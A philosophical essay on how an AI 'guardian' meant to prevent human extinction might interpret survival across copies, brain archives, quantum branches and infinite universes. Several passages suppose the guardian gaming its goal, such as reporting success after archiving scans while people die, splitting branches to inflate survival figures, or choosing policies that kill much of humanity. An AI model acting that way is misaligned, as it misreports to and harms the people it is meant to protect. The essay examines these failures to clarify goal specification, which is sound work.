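If a person is a pattern, identical copies could count as one person or as many. Deleting 999 of a thousand copies harms nobody if they are all one person, but kills 999 people if each running copy is a person. Copies would also begin to differ once they had different experiences, so a guardian that counted patterns would have to decide how much difference makes a new person. (Whether exact duplicates add value is a separate question, which matters a great deal in an infinite universe.) *Do Not Tile the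 Lightcone with Your Confused Ontology* (Kulveit, 2025) says that AIs need not share the human sense of being one particular instance, so digital people might eventually find the question of how to count copies less pressing than we do.

A common way to avoid having one person turn into two is to say that psychological continuity preserves you only if it doesn't branch. Olson points out a strange consequence of this rule. If Martians were secretly scanning his brain and creating a copy right now, which he can't rule out, he would cease to exist mid-sentence, and someone with his body and false memories would finish it. A guardian that followed the rule would have to treat a secret, painless scan of the whole population as a possible extinction, because anyone who ran the scans would end every human life, even if no one's body were touched. Defenders can reply that the original survives if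 its brain is intact, but Olson objects that this makes material continuity matter only when it is convenient.

AI successors are unlikely to have any particular person's memories, so the pattern view gives existing people no reason to think they will survive as those AIs. Whether humanity survives depends on who can count as a new member of it. Ord, for example, would extend the word "humanity" to new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. Finneron-Burns observes that people who value only what humans can do should worry less about extinction and more about whether something else can take our place. She cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who has argued for deliberately causing human extinction so that resources can go to artificial beings with better lives. A guardian that valued human capacities but not human beings could adopt the same plan.

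### The archive that nobody runs

The archive is the hardest of the five cases for the pattern view, because it preserves the information in a pattern but stops everything the pattern normally does. Olson imagines that somebody scanned the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain shortly before he died in 1951. The British Wittgenstein Society wants to question a replica and spare the man himself, while the Austrian society wants to bring back the real Wittgenstein to attract visitors. Both would have to do exactly the same thing, which is to run the scan. Olson uses this to show that the transhumanists' view leaves no room for a difference between a person and a copy. A supporter of the pattern view might accept that both societies would get Wittgenstein, but it would still be unclear where he had been since 1951.

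He might have existed all along in the scan. If so, being stored is enough to survive. A guardian could then lock everyone's scans in a vault, let their bodies die and report complete success, even though nobody would ever think, feel or speak again.

Alternatively, he might have stopped existing and started again when somebody ran the scan. This fits Parfit's relation R, which connects mental states, because a disk has none. But surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show no electrical activity, and most people would say these patients stay alive. If a person can last through an hour without brain activity, it isn't obvious why they couldn't last through a century without it.

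A compromise would be to say that people in storage survive if somebody will eventually run them. But a disk that engineers will start up in 2100 could be physically identical today to one that nobody will ever start up. The guardian could not then tell whether humanity was alive by examining the archive alone. It would have to predict what would happen later, including what it would do itself.

Another compromise is to require only that somebody could run the scans, but this needs a limit on what counts as possible. In standard quantum theory, a closed system never loses information, so the ashes, smoke and light from a burned diary still determine what was written in it, though nobody could ever read it. The same is true of a cremated brain. If recovery in principle were enough, nobody would ever have died, and the guardian would have nothing to protect. If recovery has to be practical,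 the guardian's verdict will depend on the state of engineering. Gizmodo's *This Survey Asked Neuroscientists If Memories Can Be Extracted From the Dead* reports that neuroscientists' estimates of the chance of emulating a brain from preserved tissue varied widely, with a median of around 40%.

Animalism avoids these problems because, on that view, everyone in the archive is dead. Definitions based on expected value also avoid them, since an archive that nobody will ever run adds nothing to the value of the future. None of these views supports the fractional value that de Blanc's method gave a stored humanity. A supporter of the pattern view could say that stored people survive but that their survival is worthless until they are run. That seems the most sensible position, but it means the guardian should have been told to make sure that people go on living their lives, rather than to "make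 sure that people survive."

### If digital minds are not conscious

Chalmers's argument and the pattern view's conclusion about scanning are attractive mainly because people assume that the resulting software would feel something. If it didn't, it would still remember your childhood, tell your jokes and insist that it was conscious, but it would have no experiences.

If uploads turned out not to be conscious, supporters of the psychological approach who count consciousness among the things that make us who we are would conclude that uploading kills. A pattern view that mentioned only computational organisation would still imply that everyone had survived, which most of its supporters would probably see as a reason to amend it. The animalist verdicts would not change, and neither would Finneron-Burns's, because she excludes even conscious uploads from humanity. A civilisation of unconscious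 AI successors could go on making discoveries and composing symphonies, but no one would be there to enjoy them. Functionalists who had welcomed it as a continuation of humanity would have been badly mistaken.

Sauchelli says he is not yet convinced that the laws of nature allow digital systems to have the kind of consciousness we have. In the PhilPapers Survey, 39% of those who answered thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, 27% rejected this, and the rest were undecided or gave other answers. Chalmers has argued that circuits which do the same job as neurons would preserve experience. Otherwise, he says, a patient whose neurons were gradually replaced would go on sincerely describing their experience as vivid while it faded. He finds it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience.

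That argument rests on plausibility, and no observation of the patient could confirm its conclusion. If the new parts work exactly as the old ones did, the patient will say the same things whether or not any experience remains. If a guardian tried the procedure on a few volunteers and then asked how they felt, they would say they were well in either case.

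## Death and catastrophe in many-worlds quantum mechanics

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett III proposed in 1957, implies that reality is much larger than the world we observe, without changing what people are. If it is true, many disasters that might or might not happen do happen in some parts of reality and not in others, so humanity can die out in one part and survive in another. An AI meant to protect humanity that came to believe this would have to work out whether extinction in some parts meant it had failed.

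### Branches and measure

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wavefunction, which can combine several possibilities. An electron behaves like a tiny magnet, for example, and its wavefunction can combine "pointing up" with "pointing down". But a detector only ever shows one result. In the usual textbook account, measurement makes the wavefunction collapse, so one possibility becomes real at random and the others vanish. Each possibility has a number called its amplitude, and the Born rule says that the chance of each result is the square of its amplitude. If the amplitudes are 0.6 and 0.8, the chances are 36% and 64%.

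It's hard to see why measurement should have this effect, since detectors are made of particles too. Everett's interpretation does without the collapse. When a detector measures the electron, the detector and the person reading it become part of the combination. In one part the person sees the detector show "up", and in the other the person sees it show "down". Both parts interact with the surrounding air and light, which soon leaves them with practically no effect on each other, a process called decoherence. These parts are the branches, and from the inside each looks like an ordinary world in which one thing happened. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, stresses that splitting is an approximate effect of the equations physicists already use, not an extra law of nature.

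The measure of a branch is its squared amplitude, so the two branches here have measures of 0.36 and 0.64. When a branch splits, its successors share its measure, and the total across all branches stays at 1. To find the probability of a future event, people inside a branch add up the measures of the successors where it happens and divide by the measure of their own branch. A guardian doing this can ignore the branches where humanity has already died out, because they are not successors of its own branch.

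Branching also happens outside laboratories. Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, suggests that most of it probably comes from chaotic systems such as the weather, where tiny differences grow into large ones. But not every uncertainty is about branches. The trillionth digit of pi is the same in all of them, and a vaccine with a flawed design will fail in nearly every branch where people use it. If a guardian is wrong about something like this, it is wrong in almost every branch.

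### What physicists believe

In 2025 the journal *Nature* asked researchers which interpretation of quantum mechanics they favoured. It emailed more than 15,000 who had recently published work involving quantum mechanics and invited people attending a centenary meeting, and more than 1,100 responded. According to Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, which reprinted the results, 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, a practical approach that many courses teach. Another 17% preferred views on which the theory describes only our knowledge, 15% chose many worlds, and 7% chose Bohmian mechanics, in which waves guide particles along definite paths. Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite was correct. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that opinion is divided at every career stage, so the disagreement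 is unlikely to disappear as older physicists retire.

Most of the researchers didn't answer the survey, and those who did may not be typical. Still, the results give a guardian little reason to be confident in any interpretation. The interpretations also make broadly the same predictions, so a guardian could come to accept many worlds on theoretical grounds, without observing anything unexpected.

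### Why a rational agent might weight branches by measure

If "up" and "down" both certainly happen, it is unclear what a 36% chance of "up" could mean. In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch suggested asking what someone who is about to branch should prefer. Wallace developed this idea into a formal proof that a rational person who accepts many worlds will treat measure as if it were probability. Loosely stated, his main assumptions about rational preferences are these:

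- They put the available options in a consistent order.
- They don't conflict with the preferences of one's future selves. If all your successors would rather you did one thing than another, so should you.
- They are indifferent to branching itself, as long as it doesn't change what anybody gets.
- They depend on the physical state that an act produces, however anyone describes the act.

There are also some technical assumptions, such as that very small changes to an act never reverse a preference.

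The proof starts with outcomes of equal measure. Suppose one bet pays you $100 if an electron points up, another pays $100 if it points down, and each result has a measure of one half. After the payment, a machine erases every record of which way the electron pointed. Your successors don't mind the erasure, because they care only about the money. Both bets now lead to the same physical state, with $100 in half the measure and nothing in the other half, so you should be indifferent between them.

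Now suppose one bet pays out on a single result with measure 2/3. A second bet has three possible results, each with measure 1/3, and pays out on two of them. If you take the first bet and win, you could make an irrelevant measurement that splits your branch into two equal parts. You would have no reason to mind the split, since you keep the money in both parts. You would then have three branches of measure 1/3, two of them with money, just as in the second bet. So the two bets are equally good, and their value depends on the total measure of the branches that contain the reward.

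The last step puts numbers on rewards of different sizes. Give the best reward a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If you would accept a middling reward in every branch in exchange for the best reward in 70% of the measure and the worst in the rest, its utility is 0.7. Wallace proves that a rational agent chooses the act with the highest value of

Σ w_i · u_i,

where w_i is the measure of branch i and u_i is the utility of what happens there. This is the ordinary formula for expected utility, with measure in place of probability.

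### Why not count the branches?

Wallace shows that weighting every branch equally makes a bet's value depend on later measurements that add no reward, though equal weighting may seem fairer because each branch contains a version of you who feels fully real. Suppose you receive a reward of value r in one of two branches. With equal weights, the bet is worth r/2. If the winner then makes another two-way measurement, two of the three branches contain the reward, so the same bet is worth 2r/3, even though the winner gained nothing from the second measurement.

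A guardian that counted branches could increase the share in which humanity survives without making anyone safer. Suppose humanity survives in one branch and dies out in another. By measuring ten electrons in the first branch, the guardian could split that branch into 1,024, then report that humanity had survived in 99.9% of all the branches.

Even this calculation assumes that branches can be counted, and in quantum mechanics they can't. Splitting is continuous, and the number of branches depends on how finely you distinguish them. In *Three kinds of branching universe* (2005), an unpublished paper he warns he may no longer endorse, Wallace compares caring about the number of branches to wanting to date someone with a prime number of atoms in their body. Nothing you could do would bring you closer to satisfying the wish. Measure doesn't have this problem, because dividing a branch more finely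 leaves its total measure the same.

### Measure as a degree of care

Greaves accepts that someone who knows all the relevant facts about a coming split has nothing left to be uncertain about, and she treats the numbers that look like probabilities as degrees of care. On her view, the person should care about all their future branches, each in proportion to its measure. She calls these degrees of care, taken together, a caring measure.

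A guardian could therefore keep Greaves's later definition of existential catastrophe, which depends on a large loss of expected value, and weight quantum outcomes by their measure. Arming a bomb that will kill everyone in branches with 95% of the measure would be as bad as arming one that has a 95% chance of killing everyone in a single world. If the guardian's utilities stay the same, it will make the same choices whether it believes in many worlds or in ordinary chance, so it doesn't have to settle which is right, a question on which physicists disagree.

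Greaves doesn't think Deutsch and Wallace have proved that people must care in this way. In their earlier arguments, they assumed that it makes no difference how an experimenter carries out a measurement if the quantity measured, the initial state and the rewards are the same. That assumption is natural if only one result will happen and nobody knows which, but it is less obvious if every result will happen, because two pieces of apparatus might produce different patterns of branches, and somebody could care about the pattern. Greaves would accept caring by measure as a basic principle, and she takes their argument to show that the principle is coherent.

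*Probability in the Everett World* asks what would make one caring measure better than another. If there were only one history, we could at least try to answer this by looking at how often each result happens. With many worlds, every sequence of results happens somewhere, so frequencies can't play the same role.

### Doubts about the proof

*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) points out that Wallace has shown only that his assumptions imply the Born rule. Anyone who rejects the conclusion can therefore reject an assumption. Wallace's reply to a rule that the philosopher David Albert proposed, though not seriously, shows how much the argument depends on those assumptions. Albert's agent multiplies the measure of each branch by his body weight there, on the grounds that there is more of him in branches where he is fatter. Wallace replies that this agent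 would want his lucky successors to gain weight and his unlucky ones to diet, although none of them would care about dieting. The agent would then be in conflict with his future selves, which the second assumption forbids.

Wallace defends that assumption by arguing that people branch all the time, so someone constantly in conflict with their successors couldn't carry out any plan. This is a good reason to accept the assumption for everyday decisions, but it seems weaker for a single decision about the whole future, where someone might accept one conflict for the sake of something important.

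Another objection is that the argument is circular. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) notes that Wallace uses decoherence to explain what branches are, and this may already assume the Born rule. Decoherence never separates branches perfectly. Physicists ignore the remaining interference between them because its amplitude is tiny, but if amplitude has nothing to do with probability or importance, it isn't clear why a tiny amplitude should be negligible. A defender could answer that physicists ignore small ripples in any theory of waves, without thinking of them as improbable. Greaves raises the related difficulty that branches of extremely low measure may often interfere with one another, in which case one needs a reason to neglect them before one can speak of separate worlds.

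*Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2008) raises the worry that nobody can make an effective choice between alternatives in Everett's picture. If that were right, a guardian would have no reason to prefer one policy over another. But a policy can still affect how much of the measure contains survivors. If a guardian's software reliably decides to deflect an asteroid, the guardian will deflect it in nearly all the measure, and a few strange branches where it malfunctions don't make the decision pointless.

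Wallace adds that ordinary probability has no better foundation, since people who believe in chance usually just assume they should bet in line with it. So even if his proof fails, a guardian could adopt the weighting rule as an assumption, as Greaves does.

### Surviving in some branch

On the reasoning so far, accepting many-worlds would not change a guardian AI's decisions. They would change if the AI took "humanity survives" to mean that humanity survives in at least one branch.

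The best-known argument for this kind of reading concerns one person playing a quantum version of Russian roulette, in which a measurement decides whether the player dies instantly. The physicist Euan Squires, who described the game, reasoned that because the player will never experience being dead, they can only experience survival and should always expect it. This experiment is called quantum suicide, and its supposed result, that nobody should ever expect their experience to end, is called quantum immortality.

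The philosopher David Lewis examined the idea in a lecture called "How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?". According to a University of Manchester project on his papers, he gave it in Australia in June 2001, and it was published in 2004, after his death. Lewis thought that if the wavefunction never collapses, people should divide their expectations among the future branches where they are alive, in proportion to each branch's measure. *Why We Shouldn't Pity Schrödinger's Kitty* (2019) summarises his warning that we would never die but would end up crippled, lonely and deathly ill.

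Suppose an explosion kills you in 90% of the measure, injures you badly in 9% and leaves you unhurt in 1%. The chance of a bad injury is 9% under the Born rule but 90% under Lewis's rule, because you are badly injured in nine-tenths of the measure in which you survive. Most dangers are more likely to hurt people than to miss them narrowly, so someone who kept surviving would accumulate injuries.

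The philosopher David Papineau replied that the many-minds view, a close relative of many worlds, does not encourage anyone to risk death. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes two of his arguments. He thinks a rational person takes all future branches into account, including those in which they are dead, just as a person can reasonably worry about what will happen to their garden after they die. He also accuses believers in quantum immortality of adjusting the probabilities too early. A survivor can be certain that they are alive, but it doesn't follow that their survival was certain beforehand. In *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004), Papineau went further and argued that many worlds accounts for probability better than orthodox views do.

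The physicist Sean Carroll objects that people dislike the prospect of sudden oblivion in itself. He also thinks that one successor's good fortune doesn't compensate another for dying, since they are different people once they separate. Wallace suggests that the argument for quantum immortality would apply equally if there were only one world, because nobody experiences being dead there either, yet that is no reason to expect to live for ever.

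*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* finds none of these replies decisive. In many worlds, unlike in a single world, somebody with your memories is certain to survive, though whether that person is you depends on the theory of personal identity. The paper also argues that Wallace's proof can't settle the dispute, because it only shows how to weigh outcomes once you have decided which ones matter to you. A believer in quantum immortality denies that oblivion is one of those outcomes. According to *The Costs*, "What should I expect?" can mean "What will happen?" or "In which futures will I find myself?", and believers in quantum immortality are answering the second question.

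This seems a fair defence of someone who cares only about their own experiences, but a much weaker one of a guardian, whose job concerns what happens to other people. *The Costs* limits its principle to the value that a person gets from their own experience, and allows for concern about the people one leaves behind. The defence would work as well for a guardian only if its makers had told it to give people whatever they selfishly wanted, and those people believed in quantum immortality.

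### A disaster that nobody sees coming

*The Costs* describes a catastrophe that would leave nobody behind. Our region of space may be in an unstable state, and a bubble of a more stable state could form at any moment. It would spread at the speed of light and almost certainly kill everything in its path without warning. In the story, people come to rely on a cheap form of nuclear fusion. After more than twenty years, physicists find that the running reactors ought to destroy the world within about five minutes. Most scientists eventually conclude that the reactors destroy it constantly, and that people notice only the branches where it survives. Shutting the reactors down at once would cause famine and war, so they keep running and people stop worrying.

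*The Costs* takes this as a reason to prefer quantum immortality, because it is the attitude people could tolerate. But people also get used to living below volcanoes, and most of us wouldn't take that as evidence that volcanoes are harmless. The calm people in the story are also only a tiny fraction, by measure, of those who switched the reactors on.

The story also raises a question about evidence, which could matter more to a guardian than the question about attitudes. Suppose the guardian thinks there is a 50% chance that a new reactor is safe and a 50% chance that it destroys the world in 99% of the measure each year. If a year passes without disaster, ordinary reasoning reduces the probability that the reactor is dangerous from 50% to about 1%. But the guardian might reason that somebody was bound to survive in either case, so survival is no evidence that the reactor is safe. Its estimate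 would then stay at 50% even after a thousand years without disaster, and it could never use a good safety record to rule out this kind of risk for any technology.

Papineau rejects this reasoning because the evidence is that you survived, and many worlds doesn't make your survival any more likely. *The Costs* replies that this objection assumes a hidden fact about which survivor is you, and most supporters of many worlds don't believe there is such a fact. It adds that the same objection would rule out using many universes to explain why ours is suitable for life. The dispute is unresolved, and a designer would probably want to know which view a guardian accepts before letting it approve reactors.

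If an AI guardian counted humanity as safe as long as people survived in some branch, nearly any policy would meet its standard, including switching itself off. This is because quantum mechanics gives even very improbable escapes some small measure. A guardian that judged its success by the average condition of the survivors would be more dangerous, because it could raise that average by killing everyone in every branch where life had turned out badly.

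### When the spread across branches matters

The philosopher Huw Price, challenging Wallace, has suggested a less drastic departure from the weighted sum. Someone about to branch might treat their successors as a just ruler treats subjects, and refuse to let one suffer badly so that others can gain. Wallace answers that much of this concern can be built into the utilities by making terrible outcomes count for more. But he rules out rejecting every option that gives a terrible outcome any measure, however small. That rule would not help a guardian choose anyway, because everything it could do, including nothing, would lead to disaster in some branch.

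Adam Elga describes a student who prefers physics to history but would most like to study physics in some branches and history in others. Wallace asks why the version who got history wouldn't switch to physics, since that wouldn't harm the other version. If she wouldn't switch, she must value "history, when another version of me is doing physics" more than physics alone, and one can give that outcome its own utility.

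Something similar could happen to a guardian that can save only half of humanity. Suppose four billion people live in the north and four billion in the south. The guardian could save the north in every branch, or use a quantum coin to save the north in half the measure and the south in the other half. The weighted sum is four billion either way. In a single world, the coin would give everyone an equal chance, which many people would think fairer. With many worlds, the coin would also mean that everyone survived in some branch. Someone might think this matters a great deal, and it could not be a reason to toss a coin in a single world.

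Wallace could again include the coin in the description of the outcome, but he warns that if the value of everything depended on its circumstances in this way, we couldn't define probabilities from preferences. In his 2005 paper, he mentions a case someone raised at an Oxford seminar, in which an agent chooses which of two new civilisations to start on another planet. He admits that his replies to Elga don't seem to cover such cases, and sets them aside as contrived. A guardian, however, would have to make decisions about whole civilisations.

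### Two ways to save eight billion people

Suppose a disaster threatens all eight billion people. Policy A saves five billion in every branch. Policy B saves all eight billion in branches with a total measure of one half, and nobody in the rest. The table compares them in billions of people. The rule with a bonus adds ten billion lives to the value of each branch with any survivors, because humanity continues there.

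| Rule | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5 | 4 | A |
| Survival in some branch | Yes | Yes | Neither |
| Average over branches with survivors | 5 | 8 | B |
| Weighted sum with a bonus for each branch with survivors | 15 | 9 | A |

The weighted sum for policy B is half of eight billion, or half of eighteen billion with the bonus. Policy A gets the whole bonus because every branch has survivors. This rule is compatible with Wallace's proof, since the bonus is part of a branch's utility. A guardian that believed in a single world and ordinary chance would get the same totals.

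The size of the bonus matters more if policy A saves only 3.5 billion people. Without the bonus, policy B then has the higher weighted sum, 4 to 3.5. With the bonus, policy A scores higher, 13.5 to 9, because it avoids a 50% chance of extinction. Many people would agree with that choice because they think the end of humanity would be worse than the deaths alone.

Suppose the guardian has always used this bonus and then becomes convinced that the many-worlds interpretation is true. Its instructions give the bonus if "humanity continues". If it applies those words to each branch separately, nothing changes. But it could also apply them to reality as a whole and award the bonus once if humanity continues in any branch. Policy A would still score 13.5, but policy B would rise to 14, so the guardian would switch to the policy that wipes out humanity in half the measure. It would do so without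 learning anything new about the disaster or how many people each policy saves. Since humanity would continue somewhere under practically any policy, the bonus would no longer affect the guardian's choices, and it would treat extinction as no worse than the deaths alone.

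## Losses in infinite and very large universes

The branches of a quantum universe have a total measure of 1, so a guardian AI could work out what share of them a disaster destroys. Infinite space has no such total. If it is full of stars, infinitely many planets have people on them, and losing one would still leave infinitely many. Even a finite universe could be so large that the Earth is a negligible part of it. A guardian that came to believe it was in an infinite or very large universe would need to know whether "catastrophe" refers to losses on Earth or to losses measured against the whole universe.

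### Why cosmologists take infinite space seriously

The most distant objects that astronomers can see are now about 4 × 10²⁶ metres away. Light from anything further off has not had time to reach us. According to *The Multiverse Hierarchy* (Tegmark, 2007), the case for infinitely many worlds beyond that distance rests on the assumptions that space is infinite and that matter fills it fairly evenly.

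The evidence for infinite space comes partly from the cosmic microwave background, the faint glow left over from the hot early universe. The typical size of its hot and cold spots depends on how space curves, and the observed sizes fit a space with almost no curvature. Such a space is infinite in the simplest models, but a flat space can also join up with itself, as in a video game where a ship leaves the screen on the right and returns on the left. A very slightly curved space could also close up on itself too far away for anyone to notice. Astronomers have looked for signs of such shapes and ruled out some of the smaller ones, but no measurement could rule out a very large one. Galaxies form clumps, but the clumps average out over distances above about 10²⁴ metres. Tegmark assumes that the same pattern continues further out.

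*Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, by Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, also gives a theoretical argument that inflation could produce infinite space. Most cosmologists think the early universe went through inflation, a brief period of extremely fast expansion, which would explain why space is so flat and matter so uniform. A high-energy state called the false vacuum drives the expansion. It decays at random places and times, and wherever it decays, inflation stops and ordinary matter appears. The inhabitants of such a place would call this event the Big Bang. In practically all models, the remaining false vacuum expands faster than it decays, so inflation never stops everywhere. Physicists call this eternal inflation, and it keeps producing regions like ours, known as island universes.

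Each island universe is infinite for its inhabitants, even if the whole universe is finite at any moment on an outside clock. The island keeps growing at its edges forever. Its inhabitants measure time from the end of inflation in their own neighbourhood, so regions that join the island later and later on the outside clock can all be the same age by the inhabitants' measure. Because new regions never stop joining, the space of any given age is infinite.

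This argument isn't conclusive. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* reports that Olum himself has said physicists can contrive inflationary models with a finite universe. Paul Steinhardt, who helped develop inflation, became one of its best-known critics, partly because a theory on which everything happens somewhere seems hard to test. Tegmark answers that only some of a theory's predictions need to be testable. For example, physicists accept what general relativity implies about the inside of black holes, which nobody can observe, because the theory has succeeded elsewhere.

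### Why every local history would repeat

Something can be infinite without containing everything. The digits of 0.1010010001… go on forever without settling into a repeating pattern, but none of them is a 7. Knobe and colleagues therefore need two more claims to show that histories repeat.

In quantum mechanics, only finitely many histories can happen in a region of limited size over a limited time. Two histories that are too similar interfere with each other and don't count as separate alternatives. We can therefore distinguish histories only by what happens in cells above a certain size and at moments at least a certain time apart, which makes their number finite. In classical physics there would be infinitely many histories, because a particle could be in infinitely many slightly different positions.

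The second claim is that distant regions develop independently. If a history has probability p in each region, the chance that it happens in none of n regions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, however small p is. In an infinite universe, any history with a non-zero probability will therefore happen infinitely often, with probability 1. This includes every history that exact rules such as conservation of energy don't forbid. Garriga and Vilenkin, in *Many worlds in one*, add that regions identical to ours until now may differ from it in future.

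A universe where every possible local history occurs somewhere is called a big world. Tegmark roughly estimated how far away the nearest copies are.

| What the copy includes | Distance in metres |
|---|---|
| One person | 10^(10²⁹) |
| A sphere around us with a radius of 100 light-years | 10^(10⁹¹) |
| The whole observable universe | 10^(10¹¹⁵) |

The first of these numbers is a 1 followed by 10²⁹ zeros. To get the last, Tegmark estimates that the observable universe has slots for about 10¹¹⁵ protons, the most that quantum rules allow at temperatures up to 100 million degrees. Each slot is either full or empty, so there are 2 to the power 10¹¹⁵ possible arrangements, and finding a match should take a search of about that many regions. The distance is the cube root of that number, in units of the observable universe's radius, but numbers this large look much the same after taking a cube root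 or changing units. Tegmark thinks the nearest copy of a person is probably much closer than the distance in the table, because his method treats every arrangement of matter as equally likely, whereas planets and evolution make people far more likely than a random arrangement.

### Which goals a big world affects

Knobe and colleagues point out that learning that the universe is infinite, and contains infinitely many copies of what we see here, should change some concerns and leave others unchanged. A father who runs to comfort his crying daughter wants to help her, and he needn't feel that he has achieved less because infinitely many identical girls are crying elsewhere. Someone who gives money to a bird charity to increase the number of goldfinches in the universe has a problem, because that number is already infinite. An environmentalist who protects a herd because it is the last of its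 species is mistaken, since other such herds exist elsewhere, but it might still be enough for her that there are none within 10¹⁰⁰ parsecs.

The end of civilisation can matter to people for any of these reasons. A guardian ordered to protect the people on Earth could carry on as before. One ordered to stop the universe from losing its only beings like us would conclude that no such loss was possible. An order to protect the universe's total value would cause a problem that Bostrom examined in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). His argument has roughly these steps.

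1. The universe contains infinitely many worlds with lives worth living.
2. The value of the universe is the sum of the values of its parts, and a good life counts equally wherever and whenever someone lives it.
3. The universe therefore contains an infinite amount of value.
4. Anything that one agent does changes only a finite amount of value.
5. Adding a finite amount to an infinite total, or taking it away, leaves the total the same size.
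6. So no agent can change the value of the universe, and if acts are right or wrong only because of that value, every act is as good as every other.

Philosophers call this conclusion infinitarian paralysis. Suppose the universe is an endless row of worlds, each worth 1, with the Earth first.

With the Earth: 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Without the Earth: 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Destroying the first world in an infinite row leaves as many worlds as before, because each world in the original row can be paired with the one after it. Destroying every second world wouldn't reduce the total either.

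The problem gets worse when some worlds have negative value. If the row contains infinitely many worlds worth 1 and infinitely many worth −1, the sum depends on their order. Alternating them gives running totals of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while taking two good worlds for every bad one gives totals that grow without limit. In a discussion of the essay *On infinite ethics*, a commenter cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who blamed such paradoxes on taking an infinite limit without saying how it is approached. Specifying the approach is good advice for calculations, but it leaves open which approach is right in ethics.

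Steps 1 and 4 could turn out to be false. Step 4 depends partly on dark energy, which is making the universe expand faster. Knobe and colleagues note that if the density of dark energy stays constant, nobody will ever travel beyond the region we can now observe, but if it fades, there is no limit on how far people could travel. Most philosophers who want to avoid paralysis accept the physics and change the way they compare universes.

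### Counting only what an act changes

The simplest fix is to add up the differences between outcomes instead of comparing their totals. Losing the Earth changes only one entry in the row, from 1 to 0, so the loss is 1. Knobe and colleagues describe a principle of this kind, on which you do the right thing if you increase the happiness of some finite group and affect nobody else. A guardian that followed this principle would still deflect asteroids.

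This works as long as the list of differences is finite. The list might be infinite for a guardian, which would have infinitely many exact duplicates elsewhere, all running the same program with the same information. Knobe and colleagues give the example of a novelist deciding whether to write or watch television. Most of his duplicates will probably choose whatever he chooses, so if he writes, he should expect more of them to be writing. Knobe and colleagues assume that he should ignore this, because he doesn't cause the others to do anything. But some decision theorists think an agent should choose as if it were choosing for all its copies. A guardian that did so would regard each decision as changing infinitely many worlds, so it would have an infinite list of differences to add up.

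Another drawback is that the method ranks only acts, so it can't compare two universes if no act could turn one into the other. Even then, someone might want to say that a universe where everyone is happy is better than one where everyone is in pain.

### Comparing place by place

Two universes can also be compared one place at a time. By a Pareto principle, if the first is at least as good as the second everywhere and better somewhere, it is better overall. We can therefore conclude, without calculating a total, that a universe with a living Earth is better than one that is identical except for a dead Earth.

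The principle alone can't rank two outcomes when there are both winners and losers. If a guardian could save a million people in one place by letting one person die in another, neither outcome would be at least as good as the other everywhere. Adding up the differences between the outcomes would settle this case, so people usually combine the two methods.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a place. In an example based on one from the philosopher James Cain, infinitely many immortal people start out in heaven. Person 1 moves to hell for ever on day 1, person 2 on day 2, and so on. On any given day, only finitely many people are in hell and infinitely many are in heaven, but each person spends finitely many days in heaven and infinitely many in hell. In the reverse universe, everyone starts in hell and one person a day moves to heaven for ever. The first universe is better if we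 compare the two day by day, but the second is better if we compare them person by person. Most readers would choose to be somebody in the second universe, which is a reason to compare people. A guardian that came to think of the world as made up of points in space and time, with people as patterns among them, could choose the first.

### Summing outward from a point

A third repair uses running totals. *Infinite invariant impartial consequentialism* calls this approach expansionism and ranks it first among the proposed solutions. You start at some point, add up the value inside a sphere around it, and let the sphere grow. If one universe's total eventually stays above another's, the first universe is better. In a row of worlds that stretches both ways from the Earth, with each world worth 1, the totals are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Without the Earth they are 0, 2, 4, 6. The gap is always 1,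 so losing the Earth is a loss of 1.

Whether an infinite universe counts as better than an empty one can depend on where you start adding up its value. Suppose the worlds lie along a line, with every world to the right of the Earth worth 1, every world to the left worth −1, and the Earth worth 0. If you start at the Earth and add outward in both directions, the good and bad worlds cancel and the total stays at 0. If you start ten places to the right, the total settles at 20, and if you start ten places to the left, it settles at −20.

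Expansionism also makes distance matter in a way that's hard to defend. Suppose there is an infinite row of people, one per kilometre, whose lives are each worth 1. If the same people are spread out to one every two kilometres and each life improves to 1.1, everyone is better off. But the running total grows only 0.55 times as fast, so expansionists have to call the change a disaster. A guardian that followed this rule would have a reason to pack people closely together for ever.

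A related idea is to compare averages over ever larger spheres, as Knobe and colleagues do when they define how frequent life is among infinitely many planets. This works for frequencies, but losing one planet doesn't change the average in the limit. A guardian that cared only about that average would have no reason to protect the Earth unless it thought of itself as choosing for all its duplicates. If that choice determined whether 10% or 90% of the duplicates' planets survived, it would change the average.

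Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, mention another way to avoid paralysis, which is to discount future value at a constant rate. At 1% a year, an endless future worth 1 unit each year has a finite total value of about 100. But everything more than a thousand years away makes up only about 0.004% of that total, so a guardian would hardly care whether humanity survived beyond that point.

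Tarsney and Wilkinson are fairly optimistic about extending the total view to infinite universes. On many of the proposed methods, if we can affect only a finite part of the universe, we can reason as if only that part existed. This seems right for an asteroid, a pandemic or a war. But they also describe improbable physical scenarios in which our actions would have predictable infinite effects, and they regard these as an unsolved problem. Someone who gives any weight to infinite gains might put a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite gain ahead of everything finite. *On infinite ethics* argues that even being willing to do this wouldn't help much, because the hard part is ranking different infinite outcomes and gambles between them.

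### What no ranking can do

Several theorems show that no ranking of infinite universes can have every desirable property. The simplest conflict involves an infinite row of planets numbered in both directions. Planets 0, 1, 2 and so on are flourishing, and all the negative ones are lifeless. If planet 0 dies, the Pareto principle implies that the universe is worse. But the new universe is the old one shifted by one place, so an observer who didn't know the planets' numbers couldn't tell the two universes apart. Anyone who accepts the Pareto principle therefore has to deny that two universes with the same pattern are always equally good.

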